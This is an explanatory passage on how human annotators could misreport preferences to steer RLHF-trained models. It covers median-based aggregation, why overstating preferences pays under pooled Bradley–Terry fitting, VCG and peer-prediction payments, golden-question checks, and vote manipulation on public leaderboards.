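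A single liar can do far more damage by exaggerating about a feature that nobody else cares about. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product, with a weight of 1, the largest the method allows.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0 |
| Product mentions | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 0.995 |
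| True total utility | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Apparent total after the lie | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The eleventh annotator claims to care only about exclamation marks. This makes answer b appear slightly better than a, so the method picks b, and total utility falls by about 90%. If b contained even less about the product, the method would still pick it and total utility would be closer to zero, so one strategic annotator can ruin the result.

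The example depends on the honest annotators choosing almost at random. With a weight of 0.1, they choose the accurate answer over b only 52% of the time, while the liar chooses b 73% of the time. The method treats the liar's steadier choices as a stronger preference. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would stop this lie from working, because the ten annotators who prefer accuracy would then outvote the one who prefers exclamation marks. But it would also remove real differences in how much people care.

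### The median method

The remedy that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replaces the average with a median:

1. Fit a separate reward to each annotator's comparisons, with a weight for each feature of the answers.
2. Work out which other weights would also fit that annotator's comparisons reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
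4. Score each policy by its lowest reward across this set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose five annotators give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the annotator at 3 claims 300 instead, the average rises to 60 but the median stays at 1. The annotator at −2 can't lower the median by claiming −200 either, and could move it only by reporting a weight above 1, which would move it further from −2. In the exclamation-mark example, the median weight on exclamation marks is zero whatever one annotator claims, so the accurate answer ranks first.

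The method makes the strong assumption that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so that the possible combinations form a hyperrectangle. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if the median of its weights is positive and lowers it as far as possible if that median is negative. In effect, annotators vote for more or less of each feature, and a vote between two options is strategyproof.

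Real features often conflict, since a more detailed answer is usually less concise, and the KL limit restricts the policy further. Annotators can then benefit from exaggerating again. Suppose the only choices are the two earlier answers: a, with half a unit each of detail and warmth, and b, with three quarters of a unit of detail.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
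| Annotator 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 | 0.6 |

With the median weights, a scores 0.80 and b scores 0.75, so a wins. Annotator 1 slightly prefers b. If she claims a weight of 3 on detail, the median weight on detail becomes 3, and b wins by 2.25 to 1.80.

When the box assumption holds and the method knows the reported weights exactly, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof. With weights estimated from comparisons, it is only approximately so. The most an annotator can gain by lying is, up to a constant and a logarithmic term,

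$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, and $\kappa$ is larger when those comparisons say little about some of the available policies. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Some reason to exaggerate remains because an estimation error could give a weight the wrong sign, and a larger claimed weight makes that less likely. They show that this kind of exaggeration doesn't hurt the result.

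Their second guarantee is that average utility approaches the best possible as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase. The bound on the shortfall includes a term proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of annotators and $n$ is the number of comparisons each one makes. To keep that term constant while going from 10 annotators to 100, each annotator must make 100 times as many comparisons.

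The guarantee also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more annotators join. This happens if weights are spread evenly around their average, but not in general. In the college example, the median weight on the aid information stays at −1 no matter how many users take part, while the average is 3.2. The median method would therefore leave the aid information out, just as ordinary RLHF did. The 2025 preprint reports no experiments, so we don't know how the method performs on real comparisons.

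### Why overstating a preference always pays

The median method fits a reward to each annotator, whereas standard RLHF pools all the comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies pooling in a simple model. Utilities depend linearly on features of the answers, each annotator supplies a fixed share of the labels on every question, and the trained system gets the same mix of questions as the annotators. The system picks one answer over another with the probability that the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts.

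They prove that such a system gives everyone the same expected utility as one that picks an annotator at random for each question and copies that annotator's choice. Suppose an annotator prefers one answer by 0.41 units, so that by the Bradley–Terry formula they would choose it 60% of the time. They would be better off if the system copied their preferred answer every time, so they have an incentive to choose it every time, as somebody with a much stronger preference would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the annotator's utility keeps rising the more they overstate the strength of their preferences, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

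Calling overstatement a lie is a little unfair, because a careful annotator who always picks the better answer produces the same labels, all of them true. Overstatement is dishonest here only because the model defines honesty as making mistakes at the rate the formula predicts. When annotators make no mistakes, they cannot overstate their preferences any further, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is then strategyproof in their model.

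This result differs from the opening example, where annotators who made no mistakes gained by lying about A and C. In that example the developer always used the highest-scoring answer, so a false vote for C over A could not hurt the annotators, because C was never going to win. In the model with random copying, the system sometimes has to choose between A and C, and the false vote makes it choose C more often. Real training falls between the two cases. With a weak KL limit, the trained system gives the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, so the opening example is the closer match.

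Overstatement also works against people with a lot at stake. In the college example with a choice precision of 1, low-income students already choose the aid version almost every time, so they have little room to exaggerate. If the well-off students overstate their preference and no longer choose the aid version by mistake, its share of wins falls from 42% to 20%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study methods that are strategyproof by design, such as holding a separate vote on every question or copying a randomly chosen person. These methods use only which side people take, so copying a random person loses almost all the achievable utility in extreme versions of the college example. But it lost only a limited share on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The researchers estimated each person's utilities by fitting a Bradley–Terry model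 to that person's choices. This approach may hide a group with far more at stake.

### Payments, peer prediction and quality checks

Hypothetical payments like those that Whitfill and Slocum collected are even easier to exaggerate than choices. Several schemes use real money to give annotators an incentive to answer honestly.

| Scheme | How the money works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for influence | People pay for the loss their reports cause others | Utilities that people can express in money |
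| Peer prediction | Answers earn more if they fit other people's answers | A shared ranking behind everyone's answers |
| Questions with known answers | Correct answers earn a bonus | Clear-cut questions that look like ordinary ones |
| Repeated questions | Consistent answers earn a bonus | Control over which questions people see |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges people for their influence on the outcome, so that strong preferences count in full but exaggerating them brings no benefit. Suppose three users would each pay \$1 to have answer A instead of B, and a fourth would pay \$2 to have B. A wins, by \$3 to \$2. If the fourth user claims that B is worth \$5 to her, B wins, but she has to pay the \$3 that the others lose, which leaves her \$1 worse off than if she had told the truth. If B really were worth \$5 to her, she would still gain \$2 after paying the \$3.

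*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charges of this kind for RLHF. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines them with pairwise comparisons to decide which households should shift their electricity use. A planner uses a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each household's costs from its comparisons of possible allocations, then compensates households with VCG payments. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons it makes.

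The scheme suits electricity because the planner pays households anyway and the costs are partly financial. It requires the planner to know each household's choice precision. A chatbot developer would have to charge users for influencing the model, which few would accept. And a dollar counts the same whoever pays it, so low-income students would again have little influence over the college chatbot.

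Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their reports relate to other people's, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a version for single comparisons. Suppose Ann compares answers A and B. Her payment also depends on two other annotators, one who compared a third answer, C, with B and one who compared C with A. If Ann reports that A is better, she earns 2 units when C beat B but lost to A, loses 2 when C beat A but lost to B, and otherwise gets nothing. If she reports that B is better, the gains and losses swap.

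If Ann really finds A better, she has reason to think A is strong and B is weak. Suppose she now expects C to beat B 60% of the time and to beat A 40% of the time. An honest report earns her 0.4 units on average, and a false one loses her 0.4. The scheme assumes that other annotators are honest and that everyone's choices reflect the same underlying ranking, with some noise. In real data on sushi preferences and music listening, which only roughly fit these assumptions, honest reports still earned more than false ones.

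Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, use a simpler payment for annotators who rank several items, based on how many pairs an annotator orders the same way as one randomly chosen peer. They prove that honesty is the best strategy, even for annotators who dislike risk, if each of an annotator's honest comparisons is more likely than not to match the peer's.

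This condition fails when annotators know they are in the minority. Suppose a low-income student likes answers about financial aid but knows that 80% of users dislike them. She expects an honest answer to match a peer's only 20% of the time. If each match pays a dollar, she earns 20 cents on average by answering honestly and 80 cents by lying. Paying for agreement would then remove from the data the disagreement that the developer most needs to know about.

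Peer prediction can also make people less truthful. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which participants repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. They were less truthful than people who had no financial reason to tell the truth, because they learned to coordinate on false answers. However, telling the truth took no effort in that game, and such payments are partly meant to reward effort.

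Quality checks are more common in practice than either kind of scheme. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a company that mixes questions with known answers into the work and pays a bonus to annotators who do well on them. The best of these questions look like ordinary ones and have nearly certain answers. In an experiment, these questions revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which state the option to select. When questions have no correct answer, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends having annotators relabel a random part of their work and rewarding consistency.

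These checks are good at catching lazy annotators but bad at catching those who misreport strategically. An annotator who wants to steer a chatbot's politics has no reason to answer a clear-cut factual question incorrectly. The two annotators in the opening example could report B, C, A every time and pass any consistency test.

Neither check is practical when ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better, because users choose the questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from models of different quality. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answers 70% of the time, someone who prefers them 50% of the time is probably clicking at random, and the developer can drop that person's votes. But the method would also drop the votes of an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style.

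The payment schemes and the theorems about strategic voting also make opposite assumptions about what annotators want. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that peer prediction models assume people care only about the payment, not about how anyone uses their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care only about the trained policy. Paid labelers are probably closer to the first description. People who will use the chatbot are closer to the second, and developers usually don't pay them.

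### How much reason annotators have to lie

The case for worrying about strategic annotators rests mainly on theorems showing that annotators can gain by lying. None of the work above documents a real annotator lying to steer a model. The tests of payment schemes used simulations, existing datasets or simple games, and the experiment with golden questions was about the quality of annotators' work. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems.

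Strategic lying is probably rare among paid labelers. In the random-copying model, an annotator's influence is proportional to their share of the labels. If one of 5,000 equal annotators starts choosing a preferred answer always instead of 60% of the time, the trained system gives that answer 0.008 percentage points more often. The risk of losing the job for ignoring the guidelines outweighs almost any benefit from that change.

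Lying well is also difficult. The B supporters had to know that A was B's main rival and that C had no chance of winning. A labeler sees a stream of unfamiliar answers and doesn't know how others are voting, so a lie could easily help an answer they dislike even more.

These reasons are weaker when few people supply the data or when many lie in the same way. Whitfill and Slocum's payment dataset came from five annotators. With five equal annotators, the same change in behaviour would shift the trained system's choices by 8 percentage points. A firm that supplies a large share of a developer's labels, or an organised group of users, could have a similar influence.

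Public leaderboards give people a stronger motive to misreport. Anyone can vote, and a company whose chatbot moves up the ranking may gain customers. A voter who recognises an anonymous model by its style can vote for it regardless of what it wrote. If a model has won half of 10,000 honest votes, 200 false wins raise its win rate to about 51%, which could be enough to change the order of closely matched models. The median method and peer prediction don't suit this case, because a company that buys votes isn't reporting a preference. The site would do better to limit how often each person can vote and look for unusual voting patterns.
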